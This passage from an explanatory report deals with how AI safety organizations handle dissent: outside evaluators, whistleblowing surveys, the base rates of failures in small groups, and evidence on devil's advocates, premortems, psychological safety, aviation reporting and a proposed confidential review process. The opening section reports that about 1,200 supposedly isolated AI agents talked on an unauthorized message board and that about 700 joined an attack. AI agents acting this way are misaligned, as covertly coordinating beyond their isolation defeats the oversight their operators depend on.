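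### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator can look for problems before an employee has to decide whether to report one. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood examine internal records. They reported in late August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators called their work brief, but it told the public much more about the scale of the failure than companies usually disclose, and the public did not have to rely on OpenAI's description alone.

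On September 12 Altman promised independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees, following a similar move by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing legislation that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning the companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. The objection has some force because established companies can afford auditors more easily than new competitors can, but it applies less if small developers are exempt.

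When access is voluntary, an evaluator who embarrasses the company may lose it. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals, although one of the three people dismissed had been its main technical contact. METR may not have known the facts, or it may have wanted to protect its access, and outsiders can't tell which. A law that guaranteed access would remove the second reason for silence.

The October dispute also showed that when a company gives outside evaluators access, its staff need to know what they may tell them. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, and the company said it agreed. A written rule could let staff use a recorded channel to answer any safety question from a named evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The company could then investigate a real leak, and a researcher accused of one could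 show what they had said.

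## How common these failures are

Most people who know of Leverage, Black Lotus or the Zizians heard of them because something went badly wrong. To estimate how often such groups fail, a researcher would need a list of all of them, including those that quietly succeeded, and nobody seems to have made one.

Even the number of failures depends on the definition. Those three groups are fairly clear cases, but people still dispute what happened at Nonlinear and around MIRI and CFAR. Leverage is also hard to count because some of its teams fell apart while others stayed basically normal. If the community has had 300 close-knit groups, three failures would be 1%, but if it has had only 30, five failures, including the disputed cases, would be 17%.

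### What studies of the field measure

Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community as a whole in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). In Navaie's summary, they found that its members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and that a fairly small group has a large influence on policy. Close ties and shared jargon help the community get things done, but could also lead its members to think too much alike. The researchers chose to describe this one community in depth rather than compare it with others, so their study can't show whether AI safety researchers rely on reputation more than researchers in other fields, such as particle physics.

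*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that more than 80% of collaborations on papers stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, the neighboring field that studies harms such as discrimination. If the two fields were the same size and researchers chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%. But specialists tend to work with people who know their subject, so this separation is only weak evidence of closed minds.

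Opinion surveys are limited evidence of how much people defer to others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. The arguments may convince people who study them, people who are already worried may go and read about safety, or people may pick up both the vocabulary and the worry from friends they admire. To measure deference directly, a researcher could ask people for a forecast, tell half of them what a famous colleague thinks, and see how far their forecasts move.

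In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers and asked them to predict how their colleagues would answer. The researchers predicted wrongly on several questions. Someone who misjudges what colleagues believe may keep quiet about a doubt that many of them share.

### Whether staff know how to report a concern

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin nonprofit, has surveyed staff at the leading AI companies about reporting concerns. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in 2025 on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, in the episode "The AI Whistleblower Initiative". About 55% of respondents worked for a company that said it had a reporting policy, but they did not know that the policy existed or where to find it. Roughly half had little confidence that they could judge whether something they saw was a serious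 risk. More than 90% could not name an organization that supports whistleblowers, and none was confident that the government would understand a report and act on it.

AIWI spread the survey through its own network and later through a public call, so nobody can calculate a response rate. Koch gave percentages without the number of respondents. If only 20 people answered, the true share behind the 55% could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. People who care about whistleblowing are more likely to answer and probably know the policies better than their colleagues, so ignorance of the policies may be even more common than the survey found. But people who have had a bad experience are also more likely to answer, which would make distrust look more common than it is.

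Some staff may have reasons not to find out about the reporting procedures. One respondent said it felt uncomfortable to ask about them. AIWI's *AI Companies* also cites a former insider who said that managers automatically heard when someone took the training on internal reporting. Employees may be wary of the survey too. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Koch said that an AI company he did not name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their policies.

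These results may already be out of date. Anthropic was preparing to publish its reporting policy in late 2025, and OpenAI (2026) released a revised version of its own in January. AIWI has since opened a new survey, developed with Coventry University, to staff at six companies. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so the survey includes insider trivia to catch impostors.

In a Movchan Agency poll reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. The headline refers only to safety, but the question also covered capability and accuracy, so the figure would include an engineer who said nothing about an exaggerated sales pitch.

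The figure is not unusual for office workers, either. In 2003 the management researchers Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, mostly from industries such as finance and advertising, and 85% said they had at some time felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Asking whether this has ever happened will produce a high number almost anywhere. Researchers would learn more by asking how many concerns people had last month and how many they raised.

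### Four psychiatric cases and chance

Jessica Taylor counted at least four psychiatric cases around MIRI and CFAR, including her own. Whether that suggests unusual harm depends on how many cases would have occurred anyway.

*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies from many countries and estimated that about 26.6 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, a group of 150 people followed for three years (450 person-years) would have about 0.12 expected cases, and a group of 1,000 over the same period would have about 0.8. The table shows the probability of four or more cases if each person's risk were independent of everyone else's.

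| New cases per 100,000 people a year | Expected in three years among 150 people | Chance of four or more | Expected in three years among 1,000 people | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.6 (average across studies) | 0.12 | 0.0008% | 0.8 | 0.9% |
| 44.2 (ages 18–24 in a six-country study) | 0.20 | 0.006% | 1.3 | 4.6% |
| 90.0 (highest estimate, from the United States) | 0.41 | 0.08% | 2.7 | 29% |

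Four cases of psychosis among 150 people in three years would be very hard to explain by chance, even at the highest rate. Among 1,000 people at that rate, four cases would be unremarkable. Taylor's "immediate social circle" sounds closer to 150 people, but nobody has a list of who belonged to it.

She also counted people who entered psychiatric institutions, which can happen because of severe depression or suicidal thoughts as well as psychosis. Suppose 300 in every 100,000 adults have a first psychiatric hospital stay each year, for any reason. In a circle of 1,000 people, we would then expect nine first stays in three years, so four would be fewer than expected. In a circle of 150, we would expect between one and two.

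Drug use also makes the comparison harder. The average of 26.6 leaves out psychosis diagnosed as drug-induced. Jongsma and colleagues found 177 studies, and only six of them had examined it. Taylor's episode followed a psychedelic and three nights without sleep, so it might not belong in the count. The right comparison would be with other young adults who use psychedelics and sleep badly, whose rate of psychosis is probably higher than average.

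Rates also depend on how thoroughly researchers look for cases. Studies using registers that cover a whole health system found 90.9 new cases of non-affective psychosis (the kind not tied to a mood disorder) per 100,000 people a year, while studies that counted people when they first came to a service found 17.4. Friends in a close-knit community may notice nearly every breakdown, which would make their count more like a register's. Comparing it with figures from clinics would then exaggerate the difference between the community and the general population.

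People also tend to choose which group to count after they have heard about the cases. Among 1,000 ordinary communities of 1,000 people each, about nine would have four or more cases in three years by chance, and people would notice those nine. A fairer test would start from a list that existed beforehand, such as everyone on the payroll of MIRI and CFAR in January 2015, and find out what happened to each person on it.

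### Shared money, offices and friends in Berkeley

Leverage, CFAR and Black Lotus drew on overlapping circles of friends and many of the same ideas, so their troubles may have had a common cause. Their failures are therefore weaker evidence about small groups in general than failures in three unconnected groups would be.

For a year and a half, many people in these circles also shared an office. In August 2021 Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization that runs LessWrong, opened a space in Berkeley for people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and related causes. About 500 to 600 people used it, and three organizations had their main offices there. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. In January 2023 Lightcone announced that it would close the space in March.

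Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, and Ben Pace, who later investigated Nonlinear, explained the closure in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. Habryka had supported the offices because he thought the community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He no longer trusted it that much, and thought helping it grow might be doing harm. His doubts began before FTX collapsed, though the collapse added to them. In October 2022, the month before, he wrote that many people in alignment found it hard to think clearly in their social environment. Many had told him they thought better after leaving Berkeley or getting some distance from the core of the community.

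Habryka did not know whether the work of people who moved away had really improved. They may simply be rested, or may have left because they already disagreed with everyone. He also suspected that he was gloomy partly because his surroundings had become more professional and less like the community he had enjoyed.

Pace said that for the previous year he had chosen which people and organizations to invite mainly by their standing in the community, which could come from widely read research or from a large grant from Open Philanthropy or FTX. A grant could therefore help someone get a desk at the office, where they would meet people who could recommend them for the next grant. One person at the office told Pace that they often couldn't tell whether newcomers were interested in the research or in how to get rewarded, because both kinds asked such similar questions.

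Habryka had also felt pressure to keep out interesting but socially awkward people. He gave in and later thought this was probably "a terrible mistake". Several influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts or take action against their authors, including for criticizing OpenAI's attitude to alignment. None of those who asked had posted a counterargument first.

When one donor provides much of the money, an unpopular idea has fewer chances of being funded. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of convincing any one funder. If ten funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 89%. If nine of them follow the largest, the chance is 20%. Harmful projects also get ten chances when there are ten independent funders, so concentration has some benefits. But it also leaves a critic of the largest donor with nowhere else to apply. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient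 Giving, became more important to independent groups when the FTX Future Fund disappeared. Governments and AI companies now pay for safety research too, which makes the field less dependent on one donor, though company money brings its own pressures.

Some people who used the offices did not share the organizers' view. Pace interviewed the leaders of the three organizations and 13 other people, and learned of benefits he had not known about. By early 2025 Lightcone was running another shared space, Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue that mostly hosts events, including many for people from neighboring communities. Only about 10 to 20 people work there permanently, compared with more than 100 who had lasting access to the old offices. Lightcone now charges for most things, and says this has made people less sycophantic. This is plausible, since a paying guest has less reason to flatter the host than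 someone who might lose a free desk, but nobody has measured it.

### Whether these groups only fail more memorably

Perhaps these groups fail no more often than other small, ambitious organizations, and their failures are just better known. People are more likely to remember a story about colleagues who feared catching demons from each other than one about a restaurant owner who bullied the kitchen staff. Rationalists also write a lot about themselves on public forums that keep old posts. If two communities each had ten failed groups, but people published accounts of eight in the first and only one in the second, the first would look much worse to readers.

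The 2003 interviews support this view about staying silent at work. For more serious harm, it depends on which groups are compared. A group like Leverage looks alarming beside an accounting firm, but perhaps not beside other groups whose members live together and practice intense therapy on one another. Most of the communes Kanter studied failed by her standard, and outsiders remember few of them.

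Publicity can explain why these failures are so well known, but it doesn't explain what happened inside the groups. Most struggling startups run out of money or exhaust their staff without anyone coming to fear mental contagion, so the community's ideas and its taste for psychological experiments probably affected the kind of trouble these groups had, though not necessarily how often it occurred.

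Researchers could use grant records to estimate a failure rate. They could list every small AI safety organization that Open Philanthropy funded in a given year, such as 2017, along with charities of similar size and age in another field, before looking up what became of any of them. They could then ask former staff of both kinds of organization the same questions about housing, pay, mistreatment and fear of speaking up. The study would miss groups that never applied for a grant, probably including Black Lotus and the Zizians, and some of the worst harm may happen in such groups.

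## Tests of practices that protect dissent

To protect itself, a group needs to know which safeguards work, but not how often similar groups fail. Researchers have tested some safeguards by comparing people who used them with people who did not. For others, the only evidence is an analogy with a field such as aviation, and some are proposals without evidence. Nobody seems to have run a controlled test in an AI safety group, so the evidence for even the best-tested practices comes from students, companies and hospitals.

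### Assigned critics and real dissenters

The easiest way to get an objection is to ask someone to make one. A devil's advocate argues against a plan whatever their own opinion of it. The Catholic Church created the role in 1587 to oppose candidates for sainthood, and ended it in its traditional form in 1983.

A devil's advocate seems better than no opposition. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, which found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not.

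The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an assigned critic could replace a real one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes how she tested this at Berkeley. Participants, who all favored a low sum, discussed by computer in groups of four how much money an injured person should get. The experimenters had scripted the messages that each participant saw from the others. In some groups, everyone agreed. In the rest, one member argued for a high sum, always with the same arguments, but in some of these groups the experimenter had asked that member to play devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a seemingly real dissenter had considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had mostly thought of more reasons why they were right.

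Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a real dissenter with three devil's advocates, all using the same script. The group didn't know what the first advocate believed, knew that the second agreed with the majority, and knew that the third believed the position being argued. Only the real dissenter led participants to come up with more solutions, and more creative ones, to a management problem. Because even the third advocate didn't have this effect, doubts about sincerity probably don't fully explain why people ignore devil's advocates. Nemeth thinks that people respond differently to a role because they can't persuade someone who is playing a part.

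These experiments measured participants' thoughts and ideas, not whether they reached the right decision, and the dissenters were only text on a screen. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) gives some support from an experiment with 201 employees and managers rather than students. Groups of three tended to look for information that supported their favorite option, and real disagreement among the members reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

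Real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) asked groups to divide money between two options over several rounds. Groups were less inclined to keep backing a losing option when their members disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. The role may make it easier for people to voice doubts they already have.

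In an experiment with 25 groups, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found that groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer than groups that debated a plan against a counterplan (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*).

A leader can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but can hire people who already disagree or invite a critic. When the Catholic Church considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it heard from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, but decided his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth, interviewed by Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, recommended a practice of the investment firm Finchwood Capital for groups with no dissenter. After the firm chooses a stock, its staff spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong,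 then answer questions about it. Nemeth cited no test of this practice, so it remains a proposal.

Software can also raise objections. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) put 48 people into groups of three seniors and one junior, and an AI system argued against the majority. Everyone was more satisfied with the discussion, especially the juniors. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested this again with 96 people in Korea and added a version in which the AI reworded the junior's private objections and mixed them with its own. In that version, juniors contributed more but felt less safe, and others discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine. Both studies mainly measured how people felt, so they don't show whether the groups made better decisions.

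### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, the leader tells the team to imagine that its project has failed badly. Members write down why it failed, read out their reasons and then improve the plan. Because the leader has asked for these reasons, naming a flaw is easier than attacking a plan that everyone likes.

The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularized the premortem in 2007, cited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington as evidence that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the experiment showed only that people who imagined the event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who thought it might happen. Nobody assessed whether the reasons were any good, so the extra ones may have been bad.

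Later tests are more useful. Collins describes one in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In another, 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Judges who didn't know which method each team had used found that the premortem teams listed more risks that were both original and plausible. Those teams were also better at spotting the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project on which the exercise was based. However, the test included only about 20 teams.

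Getting people to act on what they find is harder. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made them less confident, but they blamed their imagined failures more on luck and other things outside their control, and were no more likely to try to improve their results. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams through a year-long project. The teams listed an average of almost 18 reasons for failure. They often said the game was too complex, but few teams simplified it.

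EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Energy Department sites, reviewed 39 premortems done over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and strongly favored the method. The premortems were for real projects, but the people who assessed the method also used it.

An AI safety group could easily finish a premortem with only a list of outside threats, such as a competitor moving faster. To avoid this, it could ask each member for at least one reason for failure that involves the group's own choices, then either change the plan or write down why it didn't. It should also imagine that the project succeeds and still does harm, for example by helping someone build dangerous AI.

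### Writing first and letting the leader speak last

Private written judgments reveal what members think before they can copy one another. They reduced conformity in Asch's experiments, and a group can collect them with almost no effort.

The best-tested version is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. In Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of the experiments, Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and about equal in two. Most participants were students, and many of the questions had answers that the experimenters could look up.

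Writing down a verdict before discussion may make an opinion harder to give up, and people in the hidden-profile experiments already clung to opinions they had formed from incomplete facts. It is probably safer to ask members first for the facts they know and the problems they see, and to ask for a probability only after everyone has read those answers.

The case for leaders speaking last rests mainly on the laboratory evidence that discussion narrows when leaders announce their views early. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) describes a study of simulated medical emergencies that is consistent with this. Anesthesia teams felt less safe speaking up when the person leading the discussion after the simulation made negative judgments.

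In Klein's premortem, the project manager speaks first. This may be a sensible exception to the rule that leaders speak last, because a manager who starts by naming a flaw in the plan shows that criticism is welcome. Speaking last also achieves little if everyone already knows what the leader thinks. People who live with the leader usually do, so the leader may need to skip the meeting and read the group's written judgments afterwards.

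### Making it safe to speak

Even then, some members will keep quiet because they expect to be punished later for objecting. The management researcher Amy Edmondson uses the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that members won't be punished for speaking up. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, and teams that learned more performed better.

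Frazier and colleagues (2017) pooled the later research. In 33 samples with 2,802 teams, psychological safety had a correlation of 0.29 with performance, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in team performance. Its correlation with learning behavior was 0.52.

The results for individuals are a reason for caution. The correlation with performance was 0.40 when someone rated the work, but only 0.07 when researchers had an objective measure. It was 0.54 in published studies and 0.19 in unpublished ones. People may give better ratings to colleagues they feel comfortable with. AI safety groups seldom have objective measures of their research, so a group could become more comfortable and rate its work more highly without becoming more accurate.

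The questionnaires used to measure psychological safety may not be reliable. According to Psych Safety's *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, a 2024 review of 217 studies found that people answered related questions consistently, but found very little evidence that the scores were stable over time or predicted anything.

Evidence from hospitals is hard to interpret. *Psychological safety and patient safety*, a 2025 review, found nine studies with objective measures of patient safety. Five showed a significant link with psychological safety, but the review reached no clear conclusion, partly because more error reports can mean that staff feel safer or that they are making more mistakes. A small group that starts logging its errors will have the same difficulty interpreting a rise in reports.

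Managers can probably increase psychological safety. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) reports a randomized trial with more than 1,000 teams at a healthcare company, in which managers were encouraged to meet each employee alone. Teams felt safer when the meetings were about employees' own needs, while meetings about getting tasks done helped only teams that already felt moderately safe. But in a group like Leverage, where the trainer was also the boss, a private talk about someone's needs could become another way to control them.

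Psychological safety also differs from closeness. Psych Safety notes Edmondson's warning that a close-knit team may suppress disagreement. Its members may say they feel safe because none of them has ever tested whether they can disagree. Asking when they last opposed the leader and what happened next would be more informative than asking whether they feel safe.

### What airlines learned to do

In December 1978 a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The flight engineer mentioned the fuel but did not press the point. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. United soon began training crews in what airlines now call crew resource management. Junior crew learn to state a concern clearly and repeat it if necessary, and captains learn to ask for concerns and respond to them.

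Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training in 2001. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators and sometimes on real flights. The researchers could not tell whether it prevented accidents, because accidents are so rare that even a useful program may not produce a detectable drop.

Hospitals have copied the idea with mixed results. O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed 14 attempts to get medical staff to speak up. One course for anesthesiologists led them to speak up more in simulations, but a similar one had no significant effect, and only a quarter of participants challenged a fellow anesthesiologist. The reviewers doubted that training alone can change deep-rooted habits. Pilots also practice in simulators every year, and one workshop is unlikely to give a small research group comparable practice.

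Airlines also needed a way to learn from mistakes that only the people who made them had noticed. In 1974 a TWA plane hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain, but United had warned only its own pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started collecting confidential reports in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports the next year. NASA removes the names before anyone else sees the reports, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. The system has received about two million reports. They can reveal a hazard but not how common it is, because nobody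 knows how many incidents go unreported.

In a group of twelve, removing names from a report would not protect the person who made it if only two people saw what happened. Thirty such groups could share one confidential channel, run by an organization that neither employs nor funds any of them. The organization could report that "a group" had a problem without revealing which one. The aviation system supports this idea by analogy, but AI safety groups would also have to trust the organization with their secrets.

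### When officials hear an objection and go ahead

After losing the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave its staff a formal way to dissent. An employee who disagrees with a decision can accept it or ask someone higher up to decide. If the employee appeals, both sides write down the facts they agree on and where they differ, and the case can go up to the head of the agency.

In 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the agency's head, decided to launch anyway. He argued that falling foam threatened the shuttle more than its crew, who could take shelter on the space station, and that delay would put pressure on later flights. Scolese and O'Connor did not try to stop him. Discovery returned safely, but that is weak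 evidence that he was right, since shuttles had also returned safely before the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Unlike the official who made the final decision to launch Challenger, Griffin knew about the objections and gave reasons for overruling them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar procedure. An employee can submit a "differing professional opinion", which goes to a panel that includes someone from a list the employee provides. The employee can appeal if managers reject the opinion. Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its license allowed, and that the plant should shut down until its owner showed it was safe. The commission disagreed and let the plant run.

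A right to be heard doesn't guarantee that the dissenter will win, and it shouldn't, because dissenters are often wrong. It also can't stop managers from giving cost too much weight. In 2001 the commission's staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year to inspect it for cracks. The owner objected, and the commission let the plant run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

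Nobody has measured whether these procedures lead to better decisions, so they are evidence for formal dissent in small groups only by analogy. They also rely on someone above the manager who made the decision. If a group's founder is its highest authority, an appeal has to go to someone outside the group.

### What a small group can adopt

| Practice | Status | Nearest evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
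| Outside reviewers who can see secret work | Supported by analogy | Los Alamos and Livermore, rival US weapons laboratories, review each other's secret designs | Delay and leaks |
| Forecasts with dates | Tested on world events | Forecasting tournaments | Attention drifts to what is easy to score |
| Work separate from housing and therapy | Supported by analogy | Ethics codes tell therapists to avoid treating people they supervise | Higher rent and salaries |
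| Savings and friends outside the group | Only proposed | Former members' accounts | Less time and money for the work |
| Exit without gag clauses | Only proposed | OpenAI dropped most of its clauses, but nobody measured the effect | Some unfair criticism |

Forecasting is the practice with the best evidence. In a four-year tournament that Philip Tetlock helped run, about an hour of training improved people's accuracy by roughly 6% to 11%. Most questions concerned events less than a year away, so the result may not carry over to predictions about AI in 2040.

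A group can still use scoring to check whether its leader's confidence is justified. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose a leader is 90% sure of each of ten predictions and six come true. The leader's score is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 the group would have got by ignoring the leader and giving every prediction a 50% chance.

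Brennan similarly advises people who are considering joining a demanding group to do some things where an outside measure shows whether they are succeeding, to keep several groups of friends, and to be careful about joining if they have nowhere else to go. Brennan also advises them to keep work, housing and therapy separate. Leverage handled many members' meals, transportation and mail, and some members felt helpless after they left. An employer can reduce this dependence by paying in cash instead of rooms and meals, and by promising severance pay to anyone who leaves for any reason.

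Brennan recommends checking a popular belief with someone nobody in the group introduced you to. Brennan also recommends distrusting long, abstract arguments, especially if they conclude that it is fine to hurt people. A chain of ten steps that are each 90% likely, given the ones before, has a 35% chance of being right throughout. Another suggestion is to adopt "ethical injunctions", things a person refuses to do even when the argument for them seems good.

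Brennan considers hours of tense conversation about members' feelings toward one another a warning sign. Brennan also suggests that outsiders stay friends with people in a troubled group without making them defend it, which takes little effort and leaves members a way out. All of this advice comes from ten interviews and Brennan's own experience, so it is only proposed, except for the forecasting and the separation of work from therapy.

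Secrecy inside the group needs limits as well. According to Brennan, Leverage's research groups normally kept their work secret from each other, so the healthier ones could not check the others. A group that keeps its work secret from outsiders can still have two of its teams read each other's work.

### A review for twelve people with a dangerous secret

Suppose twelve people are developing a way to detect lies by AI models, and fear that others could use it to train models that lie better. They can't publish the method for comment, and a foundation pays for their work in installments. They could set up a review like this, which combines several of the practices above but is itself only a proposal:

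1. Before the work begins, the group and the foundation list eight qualified people who have never worked for, lived with or dated anyone in the group. The group may strike off two. The foundation picks three of the rest at random, two as reviewers and one in reserve, and pays them the same whatever they decide.
2. The group names the steps that need approval, such as a large experiment, sharing the method with a company, or publication. Everyday work continues without review.
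3. Each member privately sends the reviewers an estimate of the chance of serious harm and their biggest worry. The leader never sees these. The reviewers choose whom to interview and also talk to someone who has left.
4. The reviewers read the research on an offline computer at the group's office and take no copies. They start with the general argument and ask for dangerous details only when they need them. If the group refuses, they vote no.
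5. The foundation releases the next installment only if the reviewers approve. It publishes a page with the question, the votes and whether the reviewers saw everything they asked for. Their confidentiality agreement covers the method but lets them discuss the verdict and report misconduct.

The voting rule matters a good deal. Suppose each reviewer independently spots 60% of serious flaws and wrongly objects to 10% of sound plans.

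| Rule | Flawed steps stopped | Sound steps stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer can stop a step | 84% | 19% |
| Both have to object | 36% | 1% |
| The third reviewer breaks a tie | 65% | 3% |

Because nobody can undo publication, one objection should be enough to block it. A tie-break makes more sense for an experiment that the group can halt halfway.

The review makes a leak somewhat more likely. If each person with access has a 0.5% chance of leaking the method in a year, the risk of a leak that year rises from 5.8% with twelve people to 7.2% with fifteen. That increase may be worth accepting to catch most serious flaws, but the group could reasonably refuse the added risk if a leak would be catastrophic and a mistake only expensive. It could then show the reviewers only part of the method and accept a weaker check.

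The review also delays major steps. If each review takes three weeks and the group needs four a year, the delays will total twelve weeks a year. A group that expects dangerous AI within two years will be tempted to skip some reviews. Because it may come to treat every step as urgent, it should decide in advance what counts as an emergency and have the reviewers later examine any step taken without review.

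Reviewers can't judge an experiment they don't know about. A leader who wanted to hide one would need everyone who worked on it to keep quiet, and each of them could mention it in a private statement. Under strict compartmentalization, only two people might have worked on it, so the reviewers should get a list of all projects, including those that most members don't know about.

Over time, the reviewers may also grow friendly with the group and approve everything. If one step in five had a serious flaw, reviewers as good as those in the example would approve 20 steps in a row only about 4% of the time under the tie-break rule. After 20 straight approvals, the foundation could replace the reviewers, or give them an old plan with a known mistake, without telling them it is a test, and see whether they find it.
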